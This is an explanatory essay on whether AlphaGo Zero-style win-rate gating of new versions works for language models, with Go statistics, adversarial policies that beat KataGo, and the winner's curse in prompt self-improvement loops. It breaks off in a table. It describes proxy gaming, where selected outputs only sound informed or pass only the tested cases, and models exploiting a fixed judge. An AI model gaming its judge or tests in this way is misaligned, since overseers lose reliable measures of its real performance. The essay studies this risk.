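# Can win-rate selection of successors work without the rules of a game?

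## The gating match in self-play Go

When programs learned the board game Go by playing against themselves, a newly trained version replaced the old one if it won enough games in a match between them. The rules of Go determined who won each game. Can the same method pick better language models? No rules determine the winner there, so a person, another model or a partial check has to decide.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and usually gets 7.5 points in compensation, with the half point preventing draws. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned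 only from games against itself, a method called self-play (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

Successor selection is the decision whether to replace the current version of a system, the incumbent, with a new version, the challenger. A gate is a rule that promotes the challenger only if it scores high enough against the incumbent. The score is normally a win rate, the share of comparisons that the challenger wins.

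### AlphaGo Zero's evaluator

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable parameters, with a search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position to a new one, evaluates the new position with the network, and uses the result to update the estimates for the moves along that line. After 1,600 simulations, the program is most likely to play the move that the search visited most often.

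Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out a training loop whose parts run in parallel:

1. The incumbent plays 25,000 games against itself. For every position the program stores the move probabilities that the search arrived at and, once the game is over, the winner.
2. An optimiser draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's parameters. It pushes the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its forecast of the winner towards the actual winner.
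3. Every 1,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment, on a batch of 2,048 positions) the optimiser saves a copy of the parameters. Such a saved copy is a checkpoint.
4. The evaluator plays 400 games between this checkpoint and the best network so far, at 1,600 simulations a move. Both sides always choose the most visited move, for the strongest possible play.
5. If the checkpoint wins more than 55% of the games, it becomes the incumbent. It then generates the self-play games, and later checkpoints have to beat it.

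The stated purpose of the match was to ensure good training data. If a weak network had replaced the incumbent, it would have filled the store of games with weak play, and every later network would have learned from it. The evaluator did not directly control the optimiser, which ran continually and produced a new checkpoint every 1,000 steps, even when the previous one had failed its match.

This loop uses the winner of a game twice, as a training label in step 2 and as a point in the match in step 4. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game that the program plays to the end. To save computation, the program resigns self-play games that its own evaluation rates as clearly lost, so the recorded winner of those games is a forecast. DeepMind checked these forecasts against the rules by having the program play 10% of its self-play games without resigning, and the program set its resignation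 threshold so that it would give up less than 5% of games it could still have won.

The testing took fairly little compute. The three-day run took 700,000 training steps, which works out to 700 checkpoints. At 400 games per checkpoint, that would be 280,000 match games, compared with 4.9 million games of self-play.

### What 400 games can distinguish

Go programmers usually express strength as an Elo rating, a number fitted to match results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the win rate. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

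P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Turned round, a win rate w corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(w / (1 − w)) points. For w = 0.55 this is 400 × log10(0.55 / 0.45), or about 35 points. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function where the power of ten stands here. But they also equate a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, and that holds, near enough, only for base ten. With the exponential it would be 62%.)

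The formula can predict results quite well. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, had a rating of 4,858. The 327-point gap implies that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 of 100 games. In a separate match at much slower time controls, it won 89 of 100.

Ratings based only on a program's games against related versions are less trustworthy. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they fitted the scale, because "self-play bias" would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high. The developers of KataGo, an open-source Go program, similarly warn that two of their networks rated 400 points apart might not split their games at exactly the ten-to-one ratio the rating model predicts, and that the ratings may carry over even less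 well to other programs.

Silver and colleagues require the challenger to win more than 55% of its games, rather than just more than half, to avoid selecting on noise alone. If the challenger's true chance of winning a game is p, and the games are independent, its number of wins in 400 games has a mean of 400p and a standard deviation of √(400p(1 − p)). A challenger exactly as strong as the incumbent therefore averages 200 wins, with a standard deviation of 10. It needs 221 wins to pass, about two standard deviations above its average, so it passes about 2% of the time.

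The same margin also rejects real improvements. A challenger with a true win rate of 55%, a gain of 35 Elo points, averages 220 wins, one short of promotion, and passes about 48% of the time. A challenger with a true rate of 60%, a gain of 70 points, passes about 98% of the time. Missing some of the smaller gains was tolerable because training kept producing new checkpoints. Three successive checkpoints with a true rate of 55% would have an 86% chance of getting at least one through.

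These error rates assume that the games are independent, which is generous. Both players in AlphaGo Zero's match choose their most visited move without deliberate randomness, so the variety between games has to come from sources such as the random rotations and reflections that the search applies to positions before the network evaluates them. If many of the 400 games were similar, they would carry less information than 400 independent trials, and the true error rates would be higher.

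Other groups have kept the design and changed its details. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a system that also plays 400 games but sets the threshold at "at least" 55%, which lets an equal challenger through slightly more often, about 2.6% of the time. That system trained its networks to maximise their score, while the gate counted only wins. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019), West, Maire and colleagues let the length of the match vary. Their match stops as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely above or below one half, and it stops without a promotion once the interval is narrower than ten percentage points. For evenly matched players that takes about 400 games, close to DeepMind's fixed number, but a lopsided match ends far sooner. Checking the interval after every game gives chance more opportunities to decide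 the match, and West and colleagues concede that the real confidence is not exactly 95%.

### Looser gates, and none

KataGo's gate is much less demanding. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, calls it "fairly lightweight". A candidate must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network, with a search of only 300 positions a move (400 later in the run). A candidate equal to the current network passes about 53% of the time, so the gate hardly tests for improvement, though it still stops most networks that are clearly worse.

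Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applied the same kind of training to chess, went further and began to promote networks that narrowly lost their match. It had previously required a score of more than 55%. In March 2018, Linscott (2018) told contributors in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* that new networks would pass even if they lost by up to 50 Elo points, a score of about 43%. He described this as basically "always-promote" with a safeguard against large regressions, and admitted that it was "still not statistically sound".

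The table gives the chance of promotion under each rule for challengers of different true strengths. The Leela row assumes a 500-game match and ignores draws.

| Gate | True win rate 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero: more than 220 of 400 | about 0 | under 0.01% | 2% | 48% | 98% |
| KataGo: at least 100 of 200 | 0.3% | 9% | 53% | 93% | over 99% |
| Leela Chess Zero: no worse than −50 Elo | 9% | 83% | over 99% | about 100% | about 100% |

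Contributors to Linscott's thread argued for a week about whether to promote a network that had just lost its match. One of them, jkiliani, pointed out that a network measured at −18 points might well be no weaker. The standard deviation of a 500-game match is about 16 points, which supports this. He also thought that a network learns faster when it plays on what it has just learned, because its mistakes then appear in the data and training can correct them. A strict gate can keep a program at a local optimum, where every small change looks like a loss even though better play is possible.

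The critics worried that small losses would add up. One noted that a single loss of 56 points would fail, yet three networks had just passed with losses of 46, 28 and 18 points, 92 in total. Another pointed to troughs in the project's progress chart, but granted that the slowdown had started before the new rule. Michel Van den Bergh thought the chart was too flawed to support any conclusion. The same matches both selected networks and measured progress. If every network were equally strong, half would still win their match, so promoting only the winners would look like steady progress (the winner's curse, discussed below). The matches also repeated a handful of openings. The participants never settled whether the looser rule helped.

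DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which played chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) state in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and generates games with the latest parameters, "omitting the evaluation step and the selection of best player". It still overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, and in Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

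That last result is weaker evidence about the gate than it looks. If the two programs were equally strong, a given side would score 60 or better about 3% of the time, so AlphaZero was probably stronger, but the gate was only one of several differences between them. Both trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used batches twice as large. It also stopped using rotated and reflected boards as extra training data, which had helped in Go, and dropped the game-specific tuning of the search. DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day run, so the comparison is with the smaller AlphaGo Zero. The result does establish that a self-play program can reach superhuman strength without a gate.

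Few studies have tested the gate directly. West and colleagues ran training loops with and without one, but their aim was to compare training curricula. Wu removed six components of KataGo one at a time to measure what each contributed, but the gate was not one of them. *SAI* (2019) describes a program for the smaller 9-by-9 board that used "weak gating". In each generation, its developers saved ten networks, matched each against the previous network and promoted the best performer, even if it had not beaten the previous network. They could not say whether this improved learning, though it seemed to reduce swings in strength.

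Practice has stayed mixed. KataGo's 2019–2020 run still used 2 of its roughly 46 graphics processors for gating games. A later AlphaZero run, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), switched self-play to a newer network every 1,000 steps. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), evaluators play the latest network against a pool of its predecessors to track learning progress.

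If the gate is dispensable, the improvement must come from something else, most likely the search. The network of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without any look-ahead, and 5,185 with the search. The search therefore usually supplied a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training moved the network towards the search's choices and used the results of the games to correct its forecasts. The match at the end of the loop could keep a bad checkpoint from spoiling the data, but it did not produce the good ones. Go programs turned out to need the match less than any other part of the loop, so using it alone in another field would leave out the parts that mattered more.

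### The same terms for language models

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it stops. The text it has added is its answer. Because of the random choice, the same model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so a comparison between two models is a sample, just as a match is.

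The most common way to score a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Each model is scored on its own, without an opponent. But much of what people want from language models, for example advice or a readable summary, has no set of correct answers to score against.

For such tasks developers rely on a judge, a person or model that decides which answer or version wins. A judge model is a language model whose prompt contains the question, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one. To build a gate, a developer gives the incumbent and the challenger the same 400 prompts, shows the judge each pair of answers and counts how often it picks the challenger's. The arithmetic above applies unchanged to this win rate. With a 55% threshold, a challenger whose answers the judge is as likely to pick as the incumbent's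 would pass about 2% of the time. That figure accounts for the limited number of verdicts but not for errors in the verdicts themselves.

Judges also supply training data. In preference training each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable relative to answers like the rejected one. Some methods do this directly on the pairs. Others first fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a number r, commonly chosen so that

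P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

and then train the language model to produce answers with a high r. This is the Elo curve in different units, with answers in place of players. A single judge can thus take over both of the jobs that the rules did for AlphaGo Zero, labelling the training data and deciding the match.

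## What a game's rules supply to selection

In Go, picking winners went together with better play for millions of games. The argument that it will do so elsewhere rests on five premises:

1. The outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. The outcome is exact, and cheap to obtain once the game is over.
3. Winning is the goal itself and not a sign of it.
4. An opponent punishes mistakes.
5. A version that beats the incumbent is stronger in general.

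A rule-given outcome is a result that the rules of a game determine, whatever the players or onlookers think. Many things that language models produce have no such outcome, including explanatory essays, code patches (changes to a program, usually to repair a fault) and research proposals.

### The premises outside Go

Even in Go, the scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled. Silver and colleagues therefore scored AlphaGo Zero's training games under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply mechanically. Essays have no such rules, so two careful readers can disagree about which of two essays is better without either being mistaken. A patch is closer to a game because a test passes or fails, but someone has to decide what to test. Until someone does the research, a proposal can be judged only by reviewers' opinions.

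Go also produces outcomes quickly. AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 0.4 seconds a move and were limited to 722 moves, so none could last much longer than five minutes. Tests of a patch often run in minutes too, but they give exact results only for the cases they cover. A person needs minutes to read an essay properly and may judge it differently on a second reading. A proposal's outcome can take years to emerge, and it also depends on the skill and luck of the people who carried the proposal out.

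The third premise is true of Go by definition. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, complain that programs trained only to win choose poor moves once they are ahead, and often win by a small margin. This is not a fault under the rules, though someone studying the games to learn good endgame play might disagree. For the other tasks, the measured result is only a sign of what people want. A reader's preference suggests that an essay informs, passing tests suggest that a program works, and reviewers' enthusiasm suggests that a project will find something. Because selection acts on these signs, it can favour an essay that merely sounds informed, or a patch that handles only the tested inputs.

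A Go player's opponent looks for replies that exploit a bad move. Two essays, patches or proposals compared side by side do not interact, so an error in one matters only if the judge notices it. A developer can add a critic that looks for errors, but then someone has to decide whether the criticism is right. A Go opponent also punishes only the mistakes it can exploit, and in self-play it tends to miss the same ones as the player. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem that modern programs all failed, although self-play had made them very good at ordinary games. KataGo's developer responded by training the program on that one problem for a week.

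As for the fifth premise, one essay may be the most accurate, another the clearest and a third the most enjoyable. A reader who goes by whichever quality differs most between two essays can then prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Preferences among proposals can be circular in the same way. A fixed set of tests prevents this for patches by ranking them on how many tests they pass, but a patch that passes more tests may still be worse.

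### Choosing answers and choosing versions

AlphaGo Zero used game outcomes for two purposes that can be separated. Answer selection uses outcomes to make some outputs more likely in training, and version selection uses them to decide whether to promote the challenger. The two can use different measures. For example, *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* uses score for training and wins to decide promotion.

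AlphaZero dropped version selection and still improved. It kept the outcome. Silver and colleagues let the rules assign each finished game a value z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here v is the network's forecast of the result, p stands for its probability for each move and π for the search's. Only the first term contains the outcome. The natural inference is that another field has to reproduce the outcome signal, and can do without the match between versions.

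Removing a part shows that a program can work without it, but not which of the remaining parts are responsible for its performance. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) similarly notes that AlphaZero's search is the teacher, the source of the data and the player all at once, so the win rate of the whole program cannot show which of these roles produced a gain.

A thought experiment shows that training needs some information about who won. A reversed Go would have the same board and legal moves as Go, but the player with fewer points would win. A training loop that never received any information about the winner would run identically for both games, so it could not learn to play both well. AlphaGo Zero got this information from the recorded winner and from its search, which used the rules to score any line of play that reached the end of the game.

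Outcomes alone do not seem to be enough, though. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves and winners of human games. It predicted professionals' moves in 54% of positions, against 49% for the self-play network, yet AlphaGo Zero, which used the self-play network, played better within 24 hours of training. The two training methods differed in several ways, and the one using human games gave the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight. Still, the result suggests that outcomes help most when they come from the program's own new games, played with a search that finds better moves than the network would alone.

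That search needs the rules as well, because it has to know exactly which position follows each move. Nobody has an equally exact simulator of how readers will respond to the next paragraph of an essay. A field without rules must therefore find a substitute for the outcome signal and a way to produce answers better than the model's usual ones, neither of which version selection provides.

### Winning in a circle

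Selecting versions by win rate can also go in a circle, even when the outcomes are perfectly accurate. Suppose that version B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. If A is the incumbent, B will almost certainly pass a gate that requires a 55% win rate. C will then replace B, and a new challenger that plays like A will replace C. A 60% win rate corresponds to about 70 Elo points, so a chart that adds up the three promotion matches will show a gain of 211 points, even though the program is back where it began.

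A tournament among all three versions would remove the false progress. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. But equal ratings predict a 50% win rate for every pairing, and that is wrong for all of them. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the general condition. If p_AB is the chance that A beats B, Elo ratings can reproduce the win rates only if

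log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

for every three players. In the example each term is −0.41, and the sum is −1.22.

Balduzzi and colleagues also discuss a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo built on its position-evaluating network beat a version built on its move-proposing network in 70% of games. The move-proposing version beat Zen, another Go program, in every game, but Zen beat the position-evaluating version in 60% of games. All three winners would pass a 55% win-rate threshold. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs favoured the program that lost more games in two of these three pairings.

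Ordinary gated training can produce circles too. Morandin and colleagues trained Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method, on a 7-by-7 board. Each phase of training produced at least one network that solidly beat the previous best, and the gate promoted it. This continued even after the style of play had stopped evolving. When the researchers matched networks from different phases, they easily found circles of three or more, with each network beating the next, in some cases by very large margins.

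They thought the problem was mainly specific to the small board. On the full board, Leela Zero's ratings were somewhat inflated, but tests against a fixed set of opponents and against older networks confirmed that it was getting stronger. For the small board, they replaced the single opponent with 15 older networks, and every new network played 100 games against each of them.

AlphaGo Zero's developers relied on only two matches against humans, one against the European champion Fan Hui and one against Lee Sedol, to offset the inflation of Elo ratings in self-play. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Elo ratings only as supplementary information, because they depend heavily on which players are in the pool.

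Matches against unrelated programs are better evidence. Wu tested KataGo, which was trained by self-play, against ELF OpenGo, a strong program from another group, in three 400-game matches at different search settings. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games. The fifth premise therefore held up reasonably well against ordinary strong opponents on the full board.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, so a strategy can identify its opponent and then win or lose on purpose, following any chosen table of results. Such strategies are weak, however. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that circles shrink as players approach perfect play, as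 a spinning top narrows towards its tip, and they found this shape in samples of strategies from nine games.

### Adversarial policies against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a large exception near the top. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against it. The adversary had no access to the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so during search to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started from random play, it first faced early KataGo checkpoints. As its win rate rose, it faced later checkpoints and then deeper KataGo search.

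The first adversary exploited the scoring. It left stones in an area that a human would count as KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the area did not count for KataGo because those stones were still there, and the adversary won 99.9% of the games. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

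Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions a move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

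The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. At its 97% win rate against KataGo, it would have won about 195 of the 200 games in KataGo's own gating match, so the gate would have replaced one of the world's strongest Go programs with one that loses to beginners.

An ordinary self-play run is unlikely to produce such a challenger, because its networks learn from games against themselves rather than a frozen opponent. The gate itself would accept the adversary, so the protection comes from the training. A language model trained to win a fixed judge's approval is more like the adversary.

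KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but retrained versions won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tested two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

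| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
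| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. More search also helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the December 2023 network lost 65% of games when it searched 4,096 positions a move, but 27% when it searched 65,536. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment won 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

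The nine-round experiment is the most informative about version selection. By the end, KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A gate that tested it against all of them would have promoted it, but it still lost to an attacker trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. Testing against a panel of past opponents can reveal cycles of wins among them, but it provides little evidence about how a version will do against opponents nobody has tried.

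Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may rarely explore unfamiliar positions, and can settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails when the stones form a ring. They did not test this directly.

### Weak and strong transfer

On the 7-by-7 board, gated training first produced strong players and then kept promoting winners that were no better. A claim that win-rate selection "works" for language models could mean either that it produces strong models or that it doesn't go on to promote winners that are no better.

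Weak transfer means that some rounds of selection with a substitute for the rules actually improve the model. Strong transfer means that the gains continue round after round without any outside measure. AlphaGo Zero is not an example of strong transfer, because the rules of Go kept supplying outcomes throughout its training.

To tell whether a model is really better, we need an anchor, an independent measure of correctness that nobody uses for training or selection. For patches, this could be a set of hidden tests. Let q(n) be the model's score on the anchor after n rounds. Weak transfer requires q(n) to exceed q(0) for some n, by more than the same training would have achieved without selection. Strong transfer requires q(n) to keep rising until the model reaches the task's limit.

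Researchers need an anchor to find out whether strong transfer has occurred, but they cannot let it guide the process. If they use it to adjust the judge, discard bad rounds or decide when to stop, they have brought an outside measure into the process. For example, if a model improves for three rounds and gets worse in the fourth, developers who use hidden tests to pick the third version for release have shown only weak transfer.

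## Selection errors when scores are true but few

Some tasks for language models have known correct answers, so a program can score every answer without error. A comparison on only a few questions can still favour the worse version of a model. Go programs can play as many new games as their computers allow, but questions with known answers take work to produce, so developers tend to reuse one small set for many decisions.

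### The overstatement formula

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study language models that rewrite their own instructions, the text that precedes every question. The model's parameters never change. In each generation, the model proposes K new instructions, and a program scores them and the current instruction on the same n questions. The highest-scoring new instruction replaces the current one if it scores higher, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

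Let Δ_k be challenger k's true gain, the amount by which its accuracy on all questions of that kind exceeds the incumbent's. Its measured gain on the n questions is

M_k = Δ_k + c + η_k.

The term c is noise that all the challengers share. If the incumbent happens to do badly on these questions, every challenger looks better than it is. η_k is noise that affects only challenger k. Hu and Tang assume that all these terms are independent and normally distributed. The true gains have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the two kinds of noise have mean zero and standard deviations e_c and e_η.

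The noise depends on how often two versions disagree. The difference between their scores on each question is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance v is close to the share of questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. The noise variance of the average difference over n questions is v/n. In Hu and Tang's experiments, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2.

Within one generation, the measured gains have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e_η²), and real differences account for a share r = s²/σ² of the variance. Let κ_K be the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. On average, the winner leads the mean challenger by κ_K σ on the test, but its true lead is only r κ_K σ. The difference,

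(1 − r) κ_K σ,

is the amount by which the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain. The shared noise drops out because it averages zero on fresh questions and cannot affect which challenger comes first. This is the winner's curse: the candidate with the best score tends to be lucky as well as good.

Suppose the true gains of four challengers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test has 16 questions, v is 0.1 and there is no shared noise. The noise has a standard deviation of √(0.1/16), or 7.9 points, so the standard deviation of the measured gains, σ, is about 8.2 points, and true differences account for only 6% of the variance. The winner's measured lead over the average challenger is about 8.4 points, but its true lead is about 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for larger tests and for 16 challengers.

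| Questions | Measured lead, 4 challengers | True lead | Measured lead, 16 challengers | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Testing 16 challengers on 16 questions each takes as many evaluations as testing 4 on 64. The true lead is about 0.9 points either way, but the measured lead is 14.4 points with 16 questions and 4.6 with 64. With the same number of evaluations, a shorter test can therefore be about as good as a longer one at finding improvements, but much worse at estimating their size.

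Requiring a challenger to beat the incumbent adds another bias, even when there is only one challenger. Suppose the challenger's true gain is −7.9 points and the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Its score is right on average, but it passes 16% of the time, and in those cases the score overstates its gain by an average of about 12 points.

When most challengers are worse than the incumbent, a narrow win is weak evidence that the challenger is better. Without shared noise, the best rule for a single decision is to promote the winner if its measured gain exceeds −μ e_η²/s². In the example, if the average challenger is 1 point worse than the incumbent, this threshold is 15.6 points with 16 questions, so the winner must lead by at least three questions. With 256 questions, the threshold is 1 point. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the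 average challenger is as good as the incumbent.

### Measured and real gains

Hu and Tang ran such loops with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer needed), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K (school math problems). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and ran for 20 generations of four rewrites each. Another 600 questions served as the anchor.

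In some runs, every challenger was scored on the anchor. The first rewrite of a bare instruction often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first-generation challengers were improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, and the average rewrite scored 0.2 to 13.5 points lower than its incumbent, depending on the model and task. With 16 questions, the winner's true lead was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The formula predicted these ratios with an average error of 0.06.

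Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in writing before the first run of the main study, then ran each setting eight times. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The excess is the final score on the selection questions minus accuracy on the anchor.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
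|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

On TREC, the loops made large real gains even with a 16-question test, so loops can still improve when the gate is very noisy. On Banking77, also with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed about the same.

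The gap matters more once the easy improvements have been made. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the selection scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. Without an anchor, a developer would have seen steady progress even though the process had stopped producing improvements.

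Two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, showed the same bias. GEPA evolves a program's instructions and returns the candidate with the best validation score. On TREC, after 2,250 evaluations, its real gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation questions and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set overstated the gain by 26.5 points, but it also let GEPA build 91 candidates instead of 9. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, so a smaller set does not give it more candidates. It gained 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256.

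Scoring only the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions provides a small anchor that largely corrects the estimated gain. This takes 128 evaluations. In the loops with 16 selection questions, it removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to detect a gain of two or three points.

### Stricter gates and lock-in

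Greedy acceptance promotes many lucky challengers, so a stricter gate should help. Hu and Tang tried three. The first uses a McNemar test, which counts only the questions that exactly one version gets right, and promotes the challenger if chance alone would produce at least as many wins less than 5% of the time. Select-then-confirm picks a winner on half of the questions and promotes it only if it beats the incumbent on the other half. A Bayes gate uses values of μ and s from an earlier pilot run to estimate each challenger's true gain, and promotes the one with the highest expected gain if that gain is positive.

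In isolated decisions on fresh questions, the stricter Bayes gate did better than the greedy gate. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayes decision raised it by 0.28. The main reason was that the Bayes gate promoted a challenger in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy gate. Nearly 60% of the Bayes gate's promotions were still harmful.

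The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayes gate finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, but both differences were small enough to be chance. The McNemar test finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on TREC with the small model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. In those 16 runs, it promoted three challengers, while greedy acceptance promoted 41.

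One possible reason is that the loops reused their questions. The error in a measured gain is the challenger's score error minus the incumbent's. Suppose an instruction with 60% true accuracy gets 12 of 16 questions right by luck and wins promotion. On the same questions, it keeps its score of 75%. A later challenger with 65% true accuracy will get about 10 right on average, so it will usually lose despite being better. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The incumbent's luck acts as a hidden threshold, which makes greedy acceptance stricter as a run goes on. The threshold is lower if the challenger is similar enough to the incumbent to share its luck. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match had no such threshold, because a new incumbent had to win new games.

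Several measurements fit this account. With 16 questions, the incumbent's excess score relative to the starting instruction's grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. Promotions against an incumbent that had itself won on these questions overstated the gain by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh questions. In one setting with three runs, Hu and Tang also drew new questions for every generation. There were 33 promotions instead of 16, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

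They did not isolate lock-in as the cause, and it is unclear how many improvements it blocked. In the last ten generations of the runs that scored every challenger, only 2.3% of challengers were better than the incumbent by more than 1.8 points, which is roughly the anchor's measurement error. Reusing questions certainly makes the score unreliable as a record of progress, but it may even protect against bad choices.

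### Where a gate helped

In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether to have a gate at all. In their experiments, a coding agent controls a simulated robot arm through screenshots and a few tools. A second agent revises the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control rules around the first agent. In each round, the second agent reads records of the robot's attempts and proposes one change. With the gate, which Wei and colleagues call champion-challenger selection, the change takes effect only if the new harness succeeds on more of a fixed set of cases than the current one did. Without the gate, every change takes effect.

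In the ungated run with 100 cases, the success rate rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round, then fell to 34% by the eighth. The gated run rejected 22 of 30 proposals, and its success rate rose from 41% to 60% over 30 rounds. On 100 attempts at tasks not used for selection, its success rate rose from 51% to 67%.

The training curves alone would be poor evidence that the gate helps, because a gated run keeps its best score so far and its curve therefore cannot fall. Wei and colleagues ran each condition once and did not test the ungated harnesses on the other tasks. But ungated revision ended below its starting score at all four batch sizes they tried, and with batches of five cases the score fell from 40% to zero. The gated improvement on the other tasks is a little over twice its standard error, if the two sets of 100 attempts are independent.

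Gated runs with fewer cases show the winner's curse again:

| Cases per round | Gain on the selection cases | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +20 points | −4 points |
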